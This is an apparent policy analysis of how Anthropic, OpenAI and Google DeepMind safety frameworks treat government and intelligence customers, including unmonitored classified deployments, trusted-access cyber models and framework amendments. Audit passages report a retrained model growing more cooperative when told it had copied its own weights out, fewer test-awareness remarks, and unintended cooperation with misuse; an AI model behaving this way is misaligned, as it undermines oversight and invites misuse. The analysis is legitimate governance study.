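In October 2024, Anthropic introduced a rule for customers who need a model with fewer safeguards. A model on general release under ASL-3 had to withstand intensive attacks by testers, but for internal use, safety testing and "sufficiently trusted users", Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead. Anthropic had to set criteria for who qualified and show that these controls gave the same level of assurance. The controls could include vetting users, securing their access, monitoring their activity, keeping logs and preparing for incidents.

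A vaccine laboratory could meet these conditions fairly easily. Anthropic would switch off the classifier that blocks the laboratory's questions about a virus and would keep a record of what the scientists asked.

An intelligence service is harder to monitor, because it is unlikely to let a private company read prompts that may reveal whom it is spying on. If the model runs on a classified network, the developer may see very little of how it is used. Version 2.2 requires Anthropic to document how a model will meet the same criteria in a partner's own computing environment. But without monitoring, the case for equal assurance would depend mostly on vetting, which shows only who the users are.

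The rule does not specifically admit or exclude governments. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic keeps the exemption for trusted users but no longer mentions the requirement to show equal assurance, although it promises to keep its protections at least as robust as before.

### Government access to OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is based on the same idea. It gives vetted users more capable and more permissive models for defensive work, and *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) set out plans to expand it. OpenAI sorts users into tiers according to trust, mission need and how many other people their work protects. Users in higher tiers must prove their identity, sign legal attestations, meet security standards, report abuse and accept monitoring. OpenAI can move a user down a tier or cut off access.

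The plan opened the programme to government users, for work ranging from "national security missions" to public health, and promised to extend it to democratic allies. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists partnerships, as of July, with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA. OpenAI also works with the British government on cyber defence and testing. The list mostly names countries, not agencies, so a partner could be a military command or a civilian office that protects hospitals.

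In June 2026, OpenAI widened access to GPT-Rosalind for selected US government and allied partners who work on public health and biodefence. The July post does not name the partners or give the conditions. It lists three restrictions in OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons. These restrictions do not mention breaking into foreign networks.

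OpenAI runs its cyber access through a programme called Daybreak, which has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose models, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*). When OpenAI tested its models on risky requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack, the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialist model built on Sol, completed 95%.

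OpenAI tightly limited Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level. Approved business users in Daybreak got it first, and OpenAI planned a version with added guardrails for paying ChatGPT users. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reported that both versions block Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Customers who need those abilities must use GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. OpenAI released it on 5 November 2026 to a selected group in Daybreak Red.

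OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model produced working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. An intelligence service might find that condition hard to accept.

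Government offices that want a chatbot for routine work don't need any of these programmes. In August 2026, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to US agencies through an edition of ChatGPT that has the government's security approval for cloud services (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*).

### Claude Mythos and the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, is the best-documented case of an intelligence agency with access to a restricted model. It received Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 so that selected organisations could find and fix flaws in their software. About 50 organisations had access at first, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, but the White House objected,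 partly because it feared that more users would leave the government with less computing power. The US government was therefore a trusted user that also helped decide who else could have access.

The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to TechSpot's summary, *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to adapt the model and guide its use, and a person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this, and Anthropic did not comment. It is unclear whether the agency has used Mythos in live operations or the engineers have any part in them.

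Little is known about the terms of the NSA's access to Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* notes that the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's products did not apply to the NSA's supply. In June, parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

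The US government has also used Mythos for defence. An American official said that the model had found weaknesses in classified systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

### Three users who want the same model

Suppose a new model can break into well-defended networks without human help. A criminal gang wants it to extort money from hospitals, and a hostile intelligence service wants it to spy on a foreign ministry. An allied country's cyber command wants it to disable an enemy's air defences.

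OpenAI would rate this model Critical for cybersecurity. Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, so the company would have to set any limits outside it. The table compares the two companies' published rules.

| Who wants the model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | Refuse and block dangerous requests, watch for abuse, protect the weights | No cyber threshold; ASL-3 security, where it applies, should stop theft by criminals |
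| Hostile intelligence service | The same safeguards, plus checks of suspicious accounts against intelligence sources | No cyber threshold; ASL-3 security, as defined in 2025, need not stop a targeted theft |
| Allied cyber command | May apply for trusted access and has to meet requirements on its use | No cyber threshold; the company decides whether to offer access |

Both companies can easily refuse the gang and the hostile intelligence service if they apply openly. They are more likely to pose as a security firm or steal a real firm's account, so OpenAI asks for proof of identity and keeps monitoring users after approving them. The intelligence service also has a better chance than the gang of stealing the model weights, which would let it use the model without being bound by any of the access rules.

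For the ally, the outcome depends on whether the developer asks what it plans to do. OpenAI's access programme asks customers about their intended use, which helps to determine their tier. OpenAI describes the aim as defensive work without "destructive, disruptive, or malicious cyber activity". Disabling air defences is destructive, so a command that stated this purpose should not get the model through the programme. But the command could apply truthfully to protect its own networks and then use the same model for the attack. OpenAI would have to detect this through monitoring.

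The word "authorised" does not solve the problem, because a security company gets its authority from the network owner who hired it, whereas a cyber command gets its authority from its own government and attacks without the owner's consent. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that its users set. That training could keep the model out of a hospital's computers, but it might not protect an air-defence network that the command had named as the target.

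Anthropic's framework has no similar question about cyber operations. The vetting in Anthropic's 2024 plan would have covered the ally's purpose, but the plan was non-binding and dealt mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The officer in charge of the policy reviews major contracts for consistency with it, but the policy has no cyber threshold, so it contains little that a contract for offensive hacking could violate. If the Financial Times is right about the NSA, Anthropic has already accepted a customer much like the allied command.

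### Lawful programmes and catastrophic harm

The trusted-user rules mainly guard against people who misrepresent themselves, but a genuine and lawful state programme can still lead to a catastrophe.

The NSA itself provides an example from before the current models. It found a flaw in Microsoft Windows, built an exploit called EternalBlue, and kept it secret for its own operations. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Microsoft had issued a patch the month before, but many computers still lacked it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the exploit and disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which also spread by other means and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. That is far below the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but ten times the threshold in its Frontier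 Governance Framework.

Biodefence programmes carry a similar risk. In 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though a later expert panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the spores' origin. Such a laboratory is an obvious candidate for trusted access to a biological AI model.

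In both cases the programme lost control of something dangerous. A government could also cause a catastrophe through an operation that went as planned, for example by breaking into a rival's early-warning system and making the rival believe that a nuclear attack had begun. Anthropic seems to accept that states could cause a catastrophe, since its recommendation about users backed by top-tier states makes no exception for friendly ones.

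One reply is that elected governments, not AI companies, have the authority to take such risks. OpenAI argues that the democratic process should settle many of the most important questions about AI in national security, and that companies should inform that process but not decide alone. This argument has merit, because an army answers to courts and a legislature, and most people would not want a software supplier to choose which military operations go ahead.

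But a safety framework is supposed to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and authority only settles who should decide. Parliamentary approval does not make a stolen exploit less dangerous. The hostile intelligence service in the example probably also follows its own country's laws, which is why OpenAI has to add that its partners should be democratic. OpenAI also supports new legislation on some of the riskiest military uses, so it evidently doesn't think existing law answers these questions.

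The other reply is that defenders need these models before attackers get them. OpenAI expects advanced cyber abilities to spread whatever it does, so it wants to equip trusted defenders first. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely available models with the safeguards removed. A person close to Anthropic went further, saying that the best way to build a good defence is to build a good attack, according to Punto Informatico's *NSA usa Claude Mythos per attacchi informatici*.

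The evidence for defensive use is good. TechSpot reports Anthropic's statement that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and attackers can't use the ones that get fixed. The evidence for offensive use is much weaker. To attack through an unknown flaw, a cyber command has to keep it secret, which leaves its own country's hospitals and power stations exposed to anyone else who finds it. The exploit can also leak, as EternalBlue did, and then anyone can use it against unpatched computers. A developer that wanted to support only defensive work would need to know whether the command reports the flaws it finds or keeps them secret, which it could not learn by vetting the command beforehand.

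## Whether models supplied to governments are evaluated and reported

Vetting identifies a developer's customers, but the developer has to test a model to learn what it can do. Outsiders depend on what the developer publishes about those tests. Anthropic's reporting rules mention models it deploys publicly and models it uses internally, but a model made for an intelligence agency fits neither description well.

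Claude Gov is a set of Claude models that Anthropic trains to refuse fewer requests from US national-security customers. When Anthropic announced the models in June 2025, it said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

### Which models each framework covers

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to cover every "publicly deployed" model, as well as any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of the models in an earlier report. This includes any model that Anthropic runs internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

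A report can therefore cover a model that never goes on sale. The August 2026 edition discusses Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding but the company has no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already covers the risks. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release outside the company, and any significant change in the conditions of an existing deployment that means earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Moving a model to a classified network, where OpenAI might no longer be able to monitor it, could be such a change. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies in doubtful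 cases.

OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a retrained model if the original did not reach the High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that the retrained model's capabilities have risen significantly. This exception would not cover a government version of Astra, because Astra is rated Critical.

A new assessment would not necessarily lead to stricter safeguards. OpenAI can argue that the people given access will not use the model in ways that create the risk it is concerned about. For known biological and chemical weapons, that risk is terrorism by non-state actors, which almost by definition excludes an army laboratory. OpenAI's promise to publish results also covers only "major deployments", which might not include a version used by a few hundred analysts.

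OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is clearer about government customers, because it covers models deployed "externally" and an agency is outside the company. It covers internal models only in some cases, to address the risk that they evade oversight. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report if further training materially changes a model's capabilities, or if new uses materially increase the risk. Training a government version to refuse less might not change its capabilities, so the clause about new uses would matter more.

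Before an external launch, Google DeepMind reviews a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that have reached the levels for AI research. Delivery to a defence ministry is external in the ordinary sense of the word.

| Framework | Models it covers | Does a government-only version count? |
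|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Publicly deployed models and some riskier internal ones | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | New or changed deployments that could reach a threshold | Yes, unless existing reports still apply |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | External deployments and some internal ones | Yes, if the model meets the legal definitions |
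| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | External launches and some large internal deployments | Probably |

### Whether Claude Gov is "publicly deployed"

Anthropic's policy does not define "publicly deployed". On a narrow reading, the term covers only models available to the public. That would exclude Claude Gov, whose users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. Claude Gov is not an internal model either, because its users do not work for Anthropic, so the policy would require no report on it.

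On a broad reading, "publicly" means outside the company. The text gives this reading some support, because Anthropic divides models only into public and internal ones and probably did not intend to leave out models that are neither. This reading also suits the purpose of the reports better, since a government can do more damage with a model than most members of the public can.

A third possibility is to treat Claude Gov as a variant of the public model it came from. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, and its February 2026 Risk Report gives every derivative the same ASL designation as its parent model. A report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then cover the Claude Gov model built on it. But the two models differ in what they refuse, and a report on misuse has to assess refusals.

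Anthropic's practice does not settle the matter. It included Claude Gov in the February report, but the current policy lets it add models voluntarily without taking on further commitments. Its treatment of Claude Mythos Preview favours the narrow reading. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that when Anthropic announced the model, it also said it had decided not to make it publicly available. If a model used by about 50 organisations was not publicly available, one confined to classified networks is hard to describe as publicly deployed.

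### What Anthropic has published about Claude Gov

The February report contains a short assessment of the main Claude Gov model at the time, the lightly retrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran its automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another in simulated conversations. It used a somewhat simpler setup than for its newest public model because of infrastructure limitations, but thought the difference was unimportant.

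Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, including some that Anthropic had not meant it to accept. Measures of deception and sabotage barely changed, and the model did slightly worse on many measures of character. Anthropic concluded that it had no specific concern about sabotage. It redacted two passages of the assessment to protect intellectual property.

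That conclusion covers only sabotage, and Anthropic considered Claude Gov's greater cooperation with misuse not very relevant to that risk. But that cooperation is the most important result in the assessment for someone worried about what an agency might do with an obedient model. Anthropic did not publish the rate of cooperation or describe the tasks, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude Gov had become willing to discuss classified reports or to help with something much more harmful.

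The report also includes an inventory of Anthropic's models, which lists the alignment findings as "unknown" for every Claude Gov version except the one based on Sonnet 4.5. It describes the capabilities of the whole family as "presumably similar" to those of the underlying models. Anthropic may have tested the other versions in ways that the inventory leaves out, but these entries are weaker than the assurance of equal testing that Anthropic gave in 2025.

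Anthropic estimated that, excluding the use of its models at AI developers, a large majority of the sabotage risk comes from their use in major governments, where a model might slant the information that reaches decision-makers. It still rated the overall risk very low, mainly because it had found no consistent tendency towards sabotage in Claude Opus 4.6. For government work, it relied on "a few very lightweight assessments".

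In the August 2026 edition of the report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low. The misalignment section focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and covers all other models in about a page. The February edition covered them in about three pages, including the assessment of Claude Gov.

### Government versions from other developers

For other developers, much depends on whether the government gets a different model. OpenAI's government edition of ChatGPT offers its GPT-5.6 models, so a government edition does not necessarily have new weights. Google and xAI also sell government editions, called Gemini for Government and Grok for Government.

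If the model supplied to a government has the same weights as the public one, the test results in the public system card still show what it can do. Its safeguards may differ from those in the card, because a developer can switch off a classifier or relax the monitoring for one customer without changing the weights. If the developer has retrained the model, some of the tests need repeating, including xAI's test on restricted questions.

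Developers can report on models that only selected users can access. OpenAI published its Critical rating for GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved customers can use. A developer could publish a similar notice for a version supplied to an intelligence agency, giving the risk rating and the kinds of safeguards without naming the agency or its targets.

### What a developer can see and change on a classified network

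Claude Gov runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, which are separate from the commercial ones. Anthropic wrote in February that it did not monitor how people used the model on those classified clouds.

Anthropic's control in such a setting comes mostly before delivery, when it chooses the training data, tests the model and decides which version to supply. Refusals trained into the weights stay in place after the model moves to the classified cloud. A classifier can move there too, but someone with access to the network has to read its alerts. Finding and patching a jailbreak is harder still, because Anthropic has to hear about it and then get an update onto the network, which probably requires the customer's cooperation.

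Anthropic disclosed in the August Risk Report that 133 million exchanges with contractors took place over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a serious lapse, but Anthropic had records that let it count the exchanges. If a filter failed on a classified network that Anthropic did not monitor, the company would need the customer to notice and report the failure.

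Poor visibility into government use also weakens testing before delivery. Anthropic worries that an adversary could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances. To find one, testers should imitate the conditions in which people will use the model. Anthropic wrote that it knew too little about government use to be confident of catching a backdoor this way. It had seen no successful attack of this kind, however, and thought one unlikely.

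Anthropic listed several events that would cast doubt on the February report's reasoning about sabotage. One was deploying a new model where a sabotage risk clearly applies but fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behaviour. A small team of cleared engineers at an agency could easily fall below that number. Another was credible evidence that a major government using Claude relied on any language model so heavily that the model could influence high-stakes decisions. Since Anthropic does not monitor the classified systems, it would probably learn of such reliance from officials or the press.

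In December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). They could check how a company trains and tests its government models before delivery, but they would see no more of the customer's classified network than employees do.

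### What retraining does to earlier test results

Training a model to refuse less affects some test results much more than others. Results on dangerous capabilities should mostly still apply to the retrained model, because developers already try to remove refusals before measuring those capabilities. OpenAI tests its tracked capabilities on a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, and Anthropic does much the same in areas such as biology. If a version tested this way could not plan the production of a pathogen, a government version with the same knowledge probably could not either. This would no longer hold if the developer also trained the government version on new technical material.

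Results on refusals and safeguards do not carry over to modified government versions of a model. A public system card might show that a model refuses nearly all requests for help with explosives, but that result does not apply to a version trained to accept some of them. Such training can also make the model accept other requests, as Claude Gov's unintended cooperation showed.

Alignment results may only partly carry over to a retrained model. Anthropic warns that even a little retraining can significantly change how a model behaves, so it expects to repeat at least part of the alignment audit for almost every new model it deploys widely. It exempts retraining only if the run uses less than 5% of the computing power of the original fine-tuning and there is good reason to expect no substantial change in relevant behaviour. A run intended to change what a model refuses may be small enough,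 but it may not meet the second condition because its purpose is to change behaviour.

Anthropic audited a research version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it makes for testing and trains to refuse much less than the public model. This version rarely refused even when instructed to, and it became significantly more cooperative when its instructions described it as having already copied its own weights out of the company. Measures of deception and self-preservation rose modestly but stayed within the low range of other recent models. Claude Gov was retrained differently and more lightly, so it may not share these traits. But they are a reason to check whether an agency can restore refusals simply by writing new instructions.

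Both the research version and Claude Gov also produced fewer remarks about possibly being in a test. Anthropic thinks the research version still recognises tests about as often, and that the remarks had mostly accompanied refusals. If so, retraining makes it harder for an auditor to see when a model is behaving well because it suspects a test.

Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, is of limited use as a standard for government models, because Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models and states that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. A model trained to refuse less in classified work is a likely example. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also plans to use AI to search its development logs for training that departs from the public constitution. The search would need a different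 standard for a model that departs from the constitution on purpose, and outsiders could judge the model by that standard only if Anthropic published it.

### A model for intelligence analysts under version 3.4

Suppose Anthropic retrains its best public model for an intelligence agency. The new version translates intercepted messages about explosives and summarises reports on foreign weapons programmes without refusing. It runs on a Top Secret network, and the contract bars Anthropic from revealing the model's purpose. The Responsible Scaling Policy would apply as follows.

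**Thresholds (section 1).** The retraining adds little capability, so the analysts' model has the same status as its parent model under the chemical and biological weapons thresholds. If the parent has reached the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic plans ASL-3 protections, with the exemptions for trusted users described earlier. The analysts' model could also meet the threshold for misaligned systems if the agency relied on it heavily and gave it wide access to sensitive files. Anthropic concluded in February that some of its models already met that threshold.

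Under the scope rules in section 3.1, Anthropic can leave a model supplied to a government out of its next Risk Report if "publicly deployed" is read narrowly. It would also not have to do a separate analysis between reports, because that is required only for public models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones and for internal models with significantly higher risks.

**Contents and approval (sections 3.2 to 3.4).** If the model is in scope, Anthropic has to present its capability and alignment tests, describe its safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It could group the model with its parent if it justified doing so, which would be difficult for the results on refusals. If Anthropic had told readers that it monitored the model and the agency later stopped the monitoring, Anthropic would have to report the change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer,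 who is in charge of the policy, give final approval. They then share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

Under section 3.5, Anthropic may redact material to comply with national-security restrictions or contractual obligations to third parties. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, so a reader might learn that a passage was removed for national-security reasons. But if Anthropic treats the analysts' model as out of scope and never writes about it, there is no redaction to disclose.

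Section 3.6 requires a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has declared that threshold met for the company as a whole, not for one model, so it is unclear whether any particular model counts. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review whether or not these conditions are met.

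Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They can therefore see most trade secrets, but the law forbids showing classified information to people without clearance. Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers as long as at least one sees each part, so it could choose a cleared reviewer for the sections on government models. Even a cleared reviewer is not allowed to publish national security matters, but could still state publicly that the redactions conceal something material to a disagreement with Anthropic.

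In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an outside reviewer, found that this section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff. The review did not address the section on sabotage, which contains Anthropic's assessment of Claude Gov.

**Contracts and staff (section 4).** The secrecy term deserves particular attention when the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews this contract, because Anthropic accepts contractual obligations as a reason for redaction. By signing, Anthropic creates its own grounds for withholding information from the public. Before Anthropic signs, the officer could object to the term and ask for permission to publish at least the model's existence and risk rating.

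Anthropic must also share the final, unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. It could not lawfully give them classified details about the analysts' model unless they all had the necessary clearance. It would probably leave those details out of the report, so the employees who are supposed to check it would know little more about the model than the public does.

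## How the frameworks are amended

Anthropic could settle whether its policy covers Claude Gov by adding one sentence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose the change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in a changelog at the end.

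The policy gives the Trust no veto over amendments. Anthropic does not promise advance notice or public consultation, so outsiders may first see a change on the day it takes effect. Anthropic keeps the old versions on its policy page, along with redlines (copies with the changes marked) for most of the smaller updates. It lists no redline for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, and its changelog entry for that version is two sentences long, with a link to a blog post.

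At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Unlike Anthropic's board, OpenAI's does not have to approve amendments beforehand. OpenAI plans to review the framework at least once a year, but a review need not lead to a new version.

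Google DeepMind gives less detail about who must agree to a change. It published its first framework in May 2024 and replaced it in February and September 2025, each time with a blog post summarising the changes. California law also requires large developers to publish and justify material changes.

### Anthropic's versions from 1.0 to 3.4

The table lists the main changes and the reasons for them, mostly from Anthropic's changelog. The direction given for each change is an interpretation, since Anthropic does not label its amendments this way. "Loosening" means that a threshold became harder to reach or that Anthropic promised less.

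| Version | Main change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | First version | – | – |
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Full round of tests every six months instead of three, or after a fourfold rise in effective computing power | Loosening | Three months left too little time for thorough tests |
| | Threshold for models that copy themselves and adapt becomes a checkpoint for further tests | Loosening | Models at that level would not need ASL-3 |
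| | New threshold for AI research | Tightening | AI might advance faster than Anthropic can evaluate it |
| | Access controls and monitoring can replace intensive attack tests for trusted users | Loosening | Safeguards should fit the setting |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | New threshold for state weapons programmes | Tightening | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 |
| | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosening | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels |
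| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes more insiders | Loosening | The main threats do not depend on insider theft |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Goals and recommendations replace the promise to hold back unsafe models | Loosening | One developer cannot control the total risk |
| | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap | Tightening | More transparency and accountability |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | New definition of the AI research threshold | Mostly clarification | Readers had found the wording unclear |
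| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | The Trust can request external reviews and approves the reviewers | Tightening | None given |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons | Mixed | To fit the threat better |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI progress must also be double its fastest past rate to count as dramatic acceleration | Loosening | The threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |
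| | At least 200 employees see unredacted reports, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Loosening | Some details are too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows |
| | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Tightening | None given, though the previous report already did so |

None of the changelog's entries mentions military customers. They refer to states only as developers of weapons or employers of spies. The change on trusted users in version 2.0 could apply to an army, but Anthropic did not give that as a reason for it.

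Version 3.3 is hard to label as stricter or looser because it lowered one requirement of the threshold and raised another. A novel weapon now has to threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far beyond it as in version 3.0. But the model now has to replace a scarce specialist, whereas significant help to a team used to be enough.

Companies loosened several rules that had become difficult to follow. In October 2024, Anthropic reported four small breaches of its first policy. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic judged that the breaches posed minimal risk, and it had sensible reasons for both changes, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could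 calculate the margin with confidence.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would have had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the misalignment risks of any model past that threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the requirement. In the meantime, Anthropic did publish a report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

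### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier promise to hold back unsafe models with a smaller set of promises that Anthropic expects to keep whatever other companies do. The most concrete of these is to maintain at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures became recommendations for the whole industry.

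Under the old policy, Anthropic would have been expected to hold back a model that could design a new pathogen until the company could protect the model's weights from leading state hackers. Under version 3.0, it can go ahead with ASL-3 protections in place if it explains the remaining risk in a Risk Report and argues that the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic must acknowledge in these reports when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. If the comparison with other companies plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the report rather than just receive it.

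The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. It also says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them. The policy does not require the board to approve changes to the Roadmap, so Anthropic can revise these goals more easily than the policy.

Anthropic keeps a public archive of former goals, so readers can check results against what the company originally set out to do. The archive includes the original wording of the goal on automated attacks against Anthropic's classifiers, the target date of 1 January 2027, and the company's "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Part of the aim was to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams trying to get past the safeguards.

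### Commitments that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of version 3.0, Anthropic adds three commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
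- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will at least match their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own models if necessary.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

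None of these requires a delay when a competitor has a highly capable model and poor safeguards, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic left this situation out because it thinks matters would get worse if it alone stopped. It clarified in version 3.1 that it can still choose to pause in other situations.

The appendix became more relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met. Anthropic based that finding partly on future models, and the first commitment covers models that it "will imminently develop". But the commitment applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that nobody else is close. Mathur notes in her report on Anthropic's plans that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A secret government project would be even harder to rule out. The first commitment is therefore unlikely to force a delay,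 even though Anthropic has reached the level of progress it was written for.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's case for version 3.0 is that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so a promise to stop alone could leave the world less safe. If one company stops to improve its safeguards and the others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. The company that stopped also falls behind, which makes it harder to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence what others do. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

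In GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund report that a problem with incentives was a second justification for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring a threshold met could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that the highest level of protection against state hackers is not currently possible.

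The collective-action argument is strongest against an open-ended pause and weaker against a short one, which Anthropic has since shown it can manage. In late 2026 it postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work. According to Mathur, no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. A company that can delay a model voluntarily could also promise to do so under defined conditions.

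Anthropic's earlier promise was less firm than it sounded, because, as GovAI points out, every version of the policy before 3.0 had an escape clause. In version 1.0, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. This is probably the closest Anthropic's policy has come to an exception for defence, but it concerned stopping a rogue AI project rather than fighting a war.

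Version 2.0 broadened the clause considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate. The promise therefore already depended on what competitors did, but this condition was in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding.

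Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but came to like it more. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and offered something in return. They preferred the last option because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its models added. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other company published in a structured way at the time.

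Their objections are still substantial. Dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and disclosing such risks in a report will attract less attention than a pause would have. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic still judges most of its own progress, and it could have made more commitments on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for the most capable models.

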